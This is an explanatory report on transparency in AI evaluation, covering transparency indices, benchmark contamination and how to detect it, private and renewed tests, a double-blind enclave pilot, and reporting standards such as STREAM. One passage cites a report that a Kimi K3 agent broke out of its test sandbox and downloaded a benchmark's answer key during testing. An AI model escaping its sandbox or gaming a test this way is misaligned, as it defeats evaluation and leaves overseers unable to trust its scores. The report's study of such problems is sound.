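The agent papers scored lower on average than the older papers, and most of the gap comes from two fields that apply to both groups. The agent papers averaged 0 for cost and 0.56 for identity, compared with 0.50 and 1.00 for the older papers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field lowers the agent papers' average, but in their own table the average is slightly lower without that field, at 0.36.

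One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some marks are hard to reconcile. The MBPP paper got full marks for cost because it reports the computing used for training. The SWE-bench paper also reports training time, for a model its team built, but got 0 because it doesn't give the cost of running the tests. Applying the stricter rule to MBPP too would lower its score from 0.88 to 0.63 and the older papers' average to 0.59.

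Changing one mark by half a point moves an agent paper's score by 0.1, but moves the average of the eight agent papers by only about 0.01. Several disputed marks therefore wouldn't close the gap between the two groups, though they could change the order of individual papers. Twelve papers are also too few to represent the literature, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their audit a pilot. It covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it can't show how well later evaluators report their results on those benchmarks.

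### Counting disclosures without judging them

All three projects check whether information is public, but not whether the evaluation behind it was good. A paper could get full marks on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's score even if it used the wrong benchmark for its question or a contaminated training set. They acknowledge this and call their score a measure of disclosure, not of quality.

Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, which they call safetywashing. They therefore give no grades and set no pass mark, but admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading. Preventing it will be hard while each benchmark has a percentage next to its name, because readers can rank the benchmarks themselves.

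A company can earn a point on the Index either by disclosing a fact or by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100% for usage data, although no company in the Index gives detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. The rule is fair to Writer, which can't report what its customers never tell it, but someone who sees only the score could wrongly conclude that Writer had published those figures.

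A company also scores zero on an indicator whether it explains its refusal to disclose information or says nothing. Google received no credit for explaining that figures on its computing could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. Anthropic received none on the 27 indicators for which it gave the same standard sentence about competitive advantage.

### Equal weights

The Index gives every indicator one point, so publishing a change log counts as much as publishing the code and prompts for a risk test. The subject with the most indicators therefore has the most influence on the total score.

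Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) made this objection to the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a critique published by EleutherAI. They calculated that access to a model's weights and training data, which they consider the foundation of research transparency, was worth 3 points out of 100. The Index team replied that releasing the weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics answered that OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six.

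IBM came first in the 2025 results and earned seven of the nine points for evaluations. Writer came second with 72 points overall but earned only two of the nine, while OpenAI scored 35 overall and earned four. Giving evaluations more weight could therefore put OpenAI ahead of Writer.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used equal weights, because they didn't want to argue about which field matters more. They publish the score for each field so that readers can apply their own weights, and the Index also publishes its results by subject. For most purposes, these partial scores are more useful than the total.

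### Questions that don't apply

Some indicators suit one kind of developer but not another. The 2023 Index took points off BLOOM-Z, an open model from a research project, because the project didn't report which market sectors used it. Nobody monitors how people use a model after downloading it, and critics of the Index argue that doing so secretly would betray users' trust. They counted more than ten indicators that didn't suit BLOOM-Z, and their own rescoring gave it 85%. They acknowledge that they weren't neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

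The Index team replied that a developer can earn points on user data by stating that it doesn't store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might later ask about. The team's reply is more convincing for the later editions, in which companies wrote reports to a template, because a company that has the list of indicators can easily write such a statement.

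Evaluation Cards has a similar problem with temperature. Some commercial reasoning models don't let the user set it, so an evaluator has nothing to report, but the result still gets a warning. One solution is to mark the field "not applicable" and leave it out of the average, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi do, but then someone has to judge whether each field applies. They gave SWE-bench 0 for its harness because the paper describes a way of running models, though not an agent. Marking the field "not applicable" would have raised the paper's average from 0.20 to 0.25.

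### Writing to the indicators

The critics also cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They predicted that companies would hire staff to write something about every item on the list, whether or not it was useful, and that small research groups wouldn't be able to keep up. Between them, the companies scored in 2023 met 82 of the 100 indicators, so a developer could have reached 82 points by copying what others already did.

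IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, the first year the Index team supplied example answers, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of those examples. IBM clearly wrote its answers to satisfy the indicators. But it also disclosed information that outsiders could hardly have learned another way. It revealed that its Granite 3 model had cost about $10 million to build, and it was the only company to name its sources of licensed data.

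Whether it does harm when companies write their disclosures to satisfy the indicators depends on what earns a point. A company can quickly describe its model's abilities without telling anyone anything new. If an indicator requires code and prompts, however, the company has to release them, and outsiders can test whether the code works. Wan and colleagues tightened the rules in 2025 to make empty answers less likely to earn points, which partly answers the critics' objection.

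The Index can also lead companies to publish information they otherwise wouldn't. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models' weights found that 11 had published nothing about how they did it. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the Index. Its influence on the largest developers seems weaker. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to aim for a very high one.

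Auditors could also measure transparency by trying to rerun a random sample of published results. If they tried 100 and reproduced 30, they would estimate that 30% of the results are reproducible, give or take about 9 percentage points. This would take far more work per result than checking whether a database has an entry for temperature, but it would catch problems that no one had thought to put on a checklist, such as a missing prompt or a broken script. A developer could improve its score only by making its evaluations easier to repeat.

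## Secret tests and open methods: whether scale and transparency conflict

An auditor who wants to rerun a published result needs the test's questions, and evaluators often have a good reason to withhold them. Some people conclude that testing at scale and openness are in conflict. Their argument has five steps:

1. A test that evaluators run on many models becomes public.
2. Public tests end up in the data that developers train on.
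3. A model that has trained on a test gets a misleading score.
4. Tests for many models must therefore stay secret.
5. Outsiders can't check a secret test, so evaluation at scale can't be transparent.

The first three steps hold for many benchmarks, though how well they hold depends heavily on the developer. The last two are weaker, because a test can be kept secret temporarily and an evaluation includes more than its test items.

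### How test items reach a model

Researchers who want others to repeat a test usually give them the items, so most shared benchmarks are public. But a benchmark can test many models without releasing its items. *FictionalQA* (2025) mentions benchmarks whose items stay on a private server, to which researchers submit their systems.

An unpublished test can still leak when it is used. When an evaluator sends questions to a proprietary model over the internet, the developer receives them as plain text. The developer can promise not to keep them, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the evaluator then has to trust that no copy ends up in a later training run.

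*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. In *exact* contamination, the training data contains copies of test items. In *semantic* contamination, it contains items with the same meaning in different words. In *domain* contamination, it contains other items of the same kind, such as the other half of the same benchmark. Whether domain contamination should count is debatable, because it is much like practising on past exam papers, which most people would call studying.

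Deleting exact copies does not address the other two levels. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text written by other models can all point towards the right answer. An agent with internet access may obtain the answers without any of these. In August, The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that an agent had downloaded a benchmark's answer key during the test.

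### Finding contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data. Developers commonly look for long runs of words, such as 13 in a row, that also appear in a test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied this check to samples of four open collections of training text, with up to a million documents from each. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. These low rates suggest that exact copies of those benchmarks' items are rare, but the check can easily miss reworded questions.

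Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data, which the model's developers publish. They searched 1% of the data from the first training stage and all of it from later stages. For each test item, software found the training examples closest in meaning. An AI model then judged whether learning to solve each example would be enough to solve the test item.

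They found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The filters that developers describe in their model reports removed few of them, and the best filter caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. The MBPP figure is high partly because its exercises are so ordinary. For example, one asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without having seen the benchmark.

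The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in data that Olmo's developers had already tried to clean. The developers have since fixed the error.

Outsiders can seldom search a company's training data like this, so they have to examine the model instead. One method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the test items in their published order than in shuffled orders. If the model has never seen the test, the published order will rank above 99 random shuffles only once in 100 times by chance. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites work showing that later training can hide the signs of exposure.

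Another method is to see whether the model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models, which are models that have been through only the first stage of training. Each model saw a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after its answer. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the stored answer, none of which were in its input. The share of items that leaked varied enormously:

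| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent's Hy3-preview | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

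ERNIE reproduced a typing error, "examble", from one HumanEval problem, which is hard to explain unless the problem was in its training data.

A low figure is much weaker evidence that a model was not trained on the test. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but checks solutions more thoroughly. Presumably the stored text of HumanEval+ differs slightly from HumanEval's, and the matching rule was too strict to count ERNIE's output.

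All of these benchmarks are public, yet DeepSeek's model reproduced almost none of GSM8K, while Baidu's reproduced most of it. Publishing a benchmark makes contamination possible, but how a developer handles its data seems to matter a great deal.

Finished agents also show signs of exposure to secret tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 hides its grading tests from the agent during a task, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from those tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A model judge did the counting, and an agent could guess some of the rules, such as the vocal ranges for a four-part harmony. The paper also cites stronger evidence from an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model still followed the old rule.

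### How much exposure raises a score

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show that it changed the score. To measure the effect, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training data. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it jumped to near the maximum.

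The models hadn't learned any mathematics from the copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, about the same as those of the uncontaminated models. The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models, which are vastly larger than the biggest model in the experiment, which had 344 million parameters. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, while adding clean data reduced the effect.

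Singh used existing models and a stricter comparison. The test had 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options. The right option depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out. One copy of a model trained on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so for every task, one copy had seen the fact and the other hadn't.

The copies without the fact scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Most of this gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, whereas the gain on MATH had disappeared. One likely reason is that these models had learned a short fact, which is useful however the question is worded, while the MATH models had to recite a long solution. The size of the gain also depends on experimental choices, such as repeating each training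 record 32 times, so researchers can't subtract it from a real benchmark score as a standard correction.

Training on part of a benchmark can also raise a model's score on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, although the training data contained no duplicates of the second half. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the second half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

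The researchers wrote these duplicates themselves because they found none for MuSR in Olmo's data, so the result shows what contamination at that rate could do, not what had happened to Olmo's own MuSR score. Gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, although the one for MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored close to chance on it with or without the duplicates.

This is a problem for secret tests too. If an evaluator publishes half of a benchmark and hides the other half, training on the public half may raise scores on the hidden half.

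For models already on the market, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last of the four models. This probably overcorrects, because it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked item if it had never seen it. The published figures allow another check. On GSM8K, the score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, and 80.1% of the items had leaked:

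- accuracy on leaked items = (91.2 − 17.2) / 80.1 = 92%
- accuracy on the other items = 17.2 / 19.9 = 86%

On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 99% and 97%, so ERNIE did almost as well on the items it hadn't recited. It may have seen those items too, or it may have been able to solve most of the benchmark anyway. Only testing it on new questions would show which explanation is right.

Altering test questions can also change how hard they are, which makes scores difficult to compare. On 89 software tasks with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the model was less familiar with the altered tasks, but those tasks may also be harder.

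Contamination distorts comparisons most when it affects some models more than others. Suppose two models would each solve 70% of a benchmark's items without having seen any. One of them has seen a fifth of the items and solves 95% of those, so it scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%. A larger benchmark with the same share of leaked items would make this false 5-point lead look more certain. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that the useful information in a contaminated benchmark is concentrated in the few items that are both hard and unseen.

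### Renewed tests

A question only has to be secret until the models have answered it. LiveBench, which Singh cites as an example, uses recent questions and replaces them often. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming problems, and MathArena tests models on contests soon after they take place. Evaluators can publish everything afterwards, so a test for many models doesn't have to stay secret if its questions are renewed.

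Replacing a test's questions with each edition requires a steady supply of new ones and makes scores harder to compare. If a model scores 70% on each of two 100-item editions, the standard error of the difference between them is 6.5 points, so a small improvement over last year's model couldn't be distinguished from chance. The new edition may also be easier or harder than the old one, which evaluators can check by running some older models on it, if those models are still available. And since training on some items can help with similar ones, a new edition that closely resembles the old one may still inflate the scores of models trained on the old items.

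### An index with private tests and a public method

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines nine benchmarks into a single score. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index came out on October 27, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists how much each benchmark counts and whether it is private:

| Benchmark | Items × runs | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
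| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 91 × 1 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 × 1 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 × 5 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software) | 132 × 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 × 3 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (command-line science) | 70 × 3 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (science problems) | 40 × 5 | 10% | Yes |
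| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 3,000 × 1 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 × 1 | 10% | No |

Private benchmarks make up 60% of the index's weight, so if contamination raised a model's score on every public benchmark by 10 points, its index would rise by 4 points.

Artificial Analysis also publishes its scoring rules, many of its prompts and a version history, so readers can criticise the index without seeing the private questions. They can work out that each model needs about 6,250 runs, and that 91 office tasks, each attempted once, carry as much weight as 3,000 knowledge questions. Luck on a few office tasks therefore affects the index far more than luck on a few knowledge questions. But readers can't tell whether the office tasks are realistic or whether the answer keys are right.

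The 60% described as private includes tests that hide only the answers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Hiding only the answers protects a test less, because anyone with the questions can pay experts to answer them and train a model on those answers.

### Models that developers hand over

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, keeps its test data hidden from developers by having them submit their models. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, organisations provide an original, unpublished dataset and a meaningful task. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on the data in an isolated environment, using the same metrics and scoring for every model. The first tests, planned for August 2026, cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public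 safety.

AITE avoids the leak that occurs when a tester sends questions to a developer's servers. It also makes scores easier to compare, since one body runs every model. But developers have to trust NIST with their models, and participation is voluntary. A developer that expects a poor result can decline, so the ranking may leave out some of the models that buyers most need to know about.

### The "double-blind" pilot

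In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners tried a method that keeps the evaluator's prompts secret from the developer and the developer's model weights secret from the evaluator. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either the evaluator had to show the developer its prompts or the developer had to give the evaluator its model weights. They write that the new method eliminates this compromise.

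The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI. It used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. The other evaluator, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides.

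The method depends on a *secure enclave*, a computing environment whose memory the chip itself encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed *hash* of the software it is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
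2. One side starts an enclave at a cloud provider. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks for the signed hash and checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
5. Each side uploads its files in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, but the software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
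7. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to their prompts. Because Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts, they remain usable for other models. A similar trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data).

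In principle, the guarantee fails only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break the secrecy. In the pilot, however, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An evaluator who worries about Google seeing its prompts therefore still has to trust Google at several points.

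Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and two further gaps. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so AVERI agreed to run code that it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get an identical hash, because the build uses Google's private signing keys. The pilot gives much better protection than a promise not to keep the prompts, but it doesn't prove that nobody could have seen them.

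Even a perfect enclave can't show that the prompts are a fair sample of harmful requests, that AVERI's staff graded the responses consistently, or that the tested model is the one customers use. A commercial service may add filters and hidden instructions, or replace the model a month later. An evaluator could check for such differences by sending a few hundred expendable prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the responses.

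The term "double-blind" overstates what the method does. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got the drug, which keeps their expectations out of the results. AVERI's graders, however, knew they were grading Gemini. "Mutual secrecy", a phrase Trask and colleagues also use, is more accurate.

It is unclear how soon evaluators could use the method on the strongest models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 22, 2025, so the tested model was about a year old, and Google DeepMind already had a newer one in the same line, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. The tested model ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many connected ones. Trask and colleagues say the method adds less than 5% to the computing and that the main obstacle is the human work of legal agreements and code review. Their report explains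 how the test worked but doesn't include scores, so the public hasn't learned how Gemini did.

Researchers are working on other ways to check claims about AI systems without full access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists several, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data.

### What secrecy costs, and how outsiders can check

Secrecy does make faults in test items harder to find. Researchers read τ-bench's airline tasks and found that half were faulty. If the tasks had been secret, the faults might still be there.

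Readers of a secret test also have to trust the evaluator more, so the evaluator's independence matters more. Bak-Coleman objects that the AEF-1 standard makes evaluators disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test but doesn't expressly forbid control by one. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

An outside reviewer can check part of a secret test under a confidentiality agreement. If the reviewer reads a random 60 of 1,000 items and finds 6 with wrong answers, about 10% of the whole test is faulty, give or take 8 percentage points, provided the reviewer, not the evaluator, drew the sample.

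Evaluators can also publish a few sample items to show readers what the test is like. They should leave those items out of later scores and keep the number small, since developers can train models on imitations of them.

Outsiders can check a test most fully after the evaluator retires it and releases all of it. If the evaluator publishes a hash of the items on the day of the test, anyone can later compare it with the hash of the released file to confirm that nothing has changed. Delayed release does little for a buyer who has to choose a model now, but it gives the evaluator a reason to be careful, because its mistakes will eventually become public.

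### Dangerous details and the work of documentation

Evaluators may withhold items to prevent misuse as well as contamination. Some AILuminate prompts ask for help with biological or chemical weapons, and a full record of such a test could include a useful answer. Retiring the test doesn't make this material safe to publish, so evaluators need separate rules for it.

Thousands of runs can also be documented without much extra work, because most of the record needs no writing. An evaluation of 20 models may produce 50,000 responses but use only 20 sets of model settings, all of which the harness already has. The settings that Evaluation Cards found missing from most results were probably easy to record but never passed on. People still have to explain why they chose the items and what the test can't show, but only once per benchmark. Scale does conflict with transparency when transcripts have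 to be reviewed for private or dangerous material, because that work grows with the number of runs.

### What can be open while the items are secret

An evaluator can publish nearly all of the protocol without revealing any test items. This includes the model version, the settings, the scaffold, the budget, the number of items and trials, and the general instructions given with each question. The evaluator can also describe how it wrote and checked the items and how many fall under each subject. For scoring, it can release the code, the name and version of any model judge, and figures on how often the judge agreed with people. A rubric written for a particular item may have to stay secret because it reveals the answer.

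An evaluator can keep test questions secret and still publish more than an average score. If the evaluator replaces each question with a code number and publishes every model's mark on each one, outsiders can run paired comparisons, calculate their own confidence intervals and look for questions that strong models fail more often than weak ones. The responses usually have to be released later, because models often repeat the question in their answers.

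Even coded marks carry some risk, because a developer that kept the prompts could match them to the marks and learn which of its answers were right. On a true-or-false test, that would give it the whole answer key. The evaluator can prevent this by running the test where the developer can't see the prompts, or by publishing only subject averages until it retires the test items.

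## Templates and data formats for reporting an evaluation

An evaluator who will publish everything except the test items still has to decide what to report and where. Most developers use a model report, a type of document that dates to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card. The original model card describes a model's characteristics, its intended uses and how well it performs for different demographic groups.

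*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model card gives performance figures without a structured way to explain how the developer got them. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) says that a full card is a lot of work because it lists all the possible uses and breaks results down by combinations of demographic groups. Many developers now publish what they call model cards, but the details they give about their tests vary widely. Between April 2025 and February 2026, researchers proposed at least five new formats to fix this.

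### STREAM: reporting tests for chemical and biological risks

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the most detailed of the five. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* as a standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers cite results from these benchmarks when they argue that a model is safe to release.

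The three lead authors separately extended an older checklist and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to grade two real model reports, which exposed wording that readers interpreted differently.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the report has to state |
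|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Whether anyone compared a model judge with human graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The confidence interval and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how long they had |
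| Interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and for model judges, so at most 23 apply to any one evaluation. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving most of the further detail. For a human baseline, the minimum includes the number of participants and their qualifications, and full credit also requires explaining how the evaluator recruited them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets all the criteria.

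The information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives the experts' average score but the developer's report leaves it out, the developer gets no credit. This rule creates some repetition, but readers don't have to search a dozen papers to interpret a table.

McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template of fill-in-the-blank sentences to save developers time. The developer fills in the first part once, giving the threats it considered, the model versions it tested, its usual elicitation methods and its conclusions. It fills in the second part for each evaluation, describing the items, grading, results and baseline.

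A full description of a bioweapons test could be dangerous, so a developer can omit hazardous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. In the required sample question, the developer can black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, a note that about 600 words are missing replaces four steps of a protocol. Readers can still see how much detail the test demands, but they have to trust the outside body on the rest.

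### Three model reports graded with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people independently graded most of the evaluations, all three authors resolved the disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object before the grades were final.

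When each criterion is scored on the best example from any of the reports, developers at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. No single evaluation met as many. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while another in the same report met 8 of 22. For the best-documented evaluations in the other reports, the figures were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

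A detail missing from OpenAI's o3 report could have misled readers about progress. The report includes the Virology Capabilities Test, on which models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version that requires identifying every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between the two models.

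OpenAI stated which format it had used, but readers did not know why it mattered. The designers published their recommended version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have made this comparison at the time.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not how capable the new model was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

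Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so the average developer probably disclosed less. The reports came out before STREAM, so the grades don't show whether developers follow it.

### Preregistration

An evaluator preregisters a test by recording, before seeing any results, what it will run and what each outcome will mean. Other sciences adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. Under STREAM's two criteria on preregistration, a report should state whether the developer chose its score thresholds before or after the test, and whether it had shared the rule for its overall conclusion with the public or a credible outsider.

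In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the UK and US institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that the model raises novices' success rate on a task by at least 30 percentage points.

Suppose the model then meets exactly three conditions. Without a recorded rule, the developer could decide that one of the benchmarks was unrepresentative and leave the risk level unchanged. A recorded rule would still let the developer change its mind, but it would have to admit doing so. A plan that names the model variant to be tested would also expose a developer that tests ten variants and publishes only the best score.

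The main objection to fixed thresholds is that, in a young field, evaluators may learn during a test that it measures the wrong thing. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose an indicative list of worrying results that the developer can revise. They point out that OpenAI already sets such thresholds internally, and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks but could better explain how the results combine. Preregistration still seems rare in AI evaluation. The Evaluation Cards audit found no benchmark whose record linked to a plan published in advance.

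### Audit Cards, EvalCards and Eval Factsheets

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who did the testing and on what terms, which STREAM covers only briefly. It recommends that auditors justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. An audit card also covers who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It is most useful to officials and others who have to rely on an audit they didn't commission.

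Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment, where 17 of the 20 got zero. A zero there matters less when a developer tests its own model, since readers know who paid, but the reports by METR and the UK AI Security Institute also got zero. METR has since become more open about selection and payment, as in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

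EvalCards, which are unrelated to Evaluation Cards, are for people choosing a model. Dhar and colleagues designed each card as one short table, to be displayed wherever people download or buy the model. The table lists the languages and media, such as text or images, that the developer tested. For each benchmark, it gives the ability tested, the metric and the score. Developers have little extra work because they report only the tests they have already run.

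Each EvalCard has a column for the score when the prompt contains no solved examples, so that models can be compared. In the sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, that column is empty for six of the nine capability benchmarks. For GSM8K, the card gives only a score of 85.1 with eight solved examples in the prompt. The missing scores are at least easy to see, but the card has no dedicated field for the margin of error or the number of trials, so a buyer can't tell whether a two-point lead is a real difference or chance.

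Bordes and colleagues at Meta use a 27-question factsheet to document the benchmark instead of the model. The questions are grouped under who made the benchmark and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. They also cover its purpose, because a quick test that helps engineers find faults may be a poor basis for a purchasing decision. A benchmark's designer can fill in the factsheet once, and everyone who later reports a score can link to it.

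### Every Eval Ever

All the formats so far are documents that someone has to write. Every Eval Ever is a data format with a shared database, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026. Each record is a file that software can read, and it describes one run of one model. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, divide the information into five blocks:

- **Source:** who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a run or a publication
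- **Model:** which model it was, and which company's servers or local software ran it
- **Configuration:** the temperature, length limit and other settings
- **Results:** the score, the metric, the uncertainty and whether a lower number is better
- **Items (optional):** a linked file with individual prompts, responses and marks

The results block matters because the meaning of a score depends on the test. A score of 0.31 may be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test, where higher is better.

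Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers calculate it as e raised to the power of the total prediction loss divided by the text's length. On one standard text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if length means the number of tokens, and 8.79 if it means the number of words. The total loss is the same in both cases:

- loss per token = ln 5.47 = 1.70
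- loss per word = ln 8.79 = 2.17
- tokens per word = 2.17 / 1.70 = 1.28

The whole difference comes from the text having 1.28 tokens per word. A reader who compared one paper's per-token figure with another's per-word figure could wrongly conclude that the second model was much worse.

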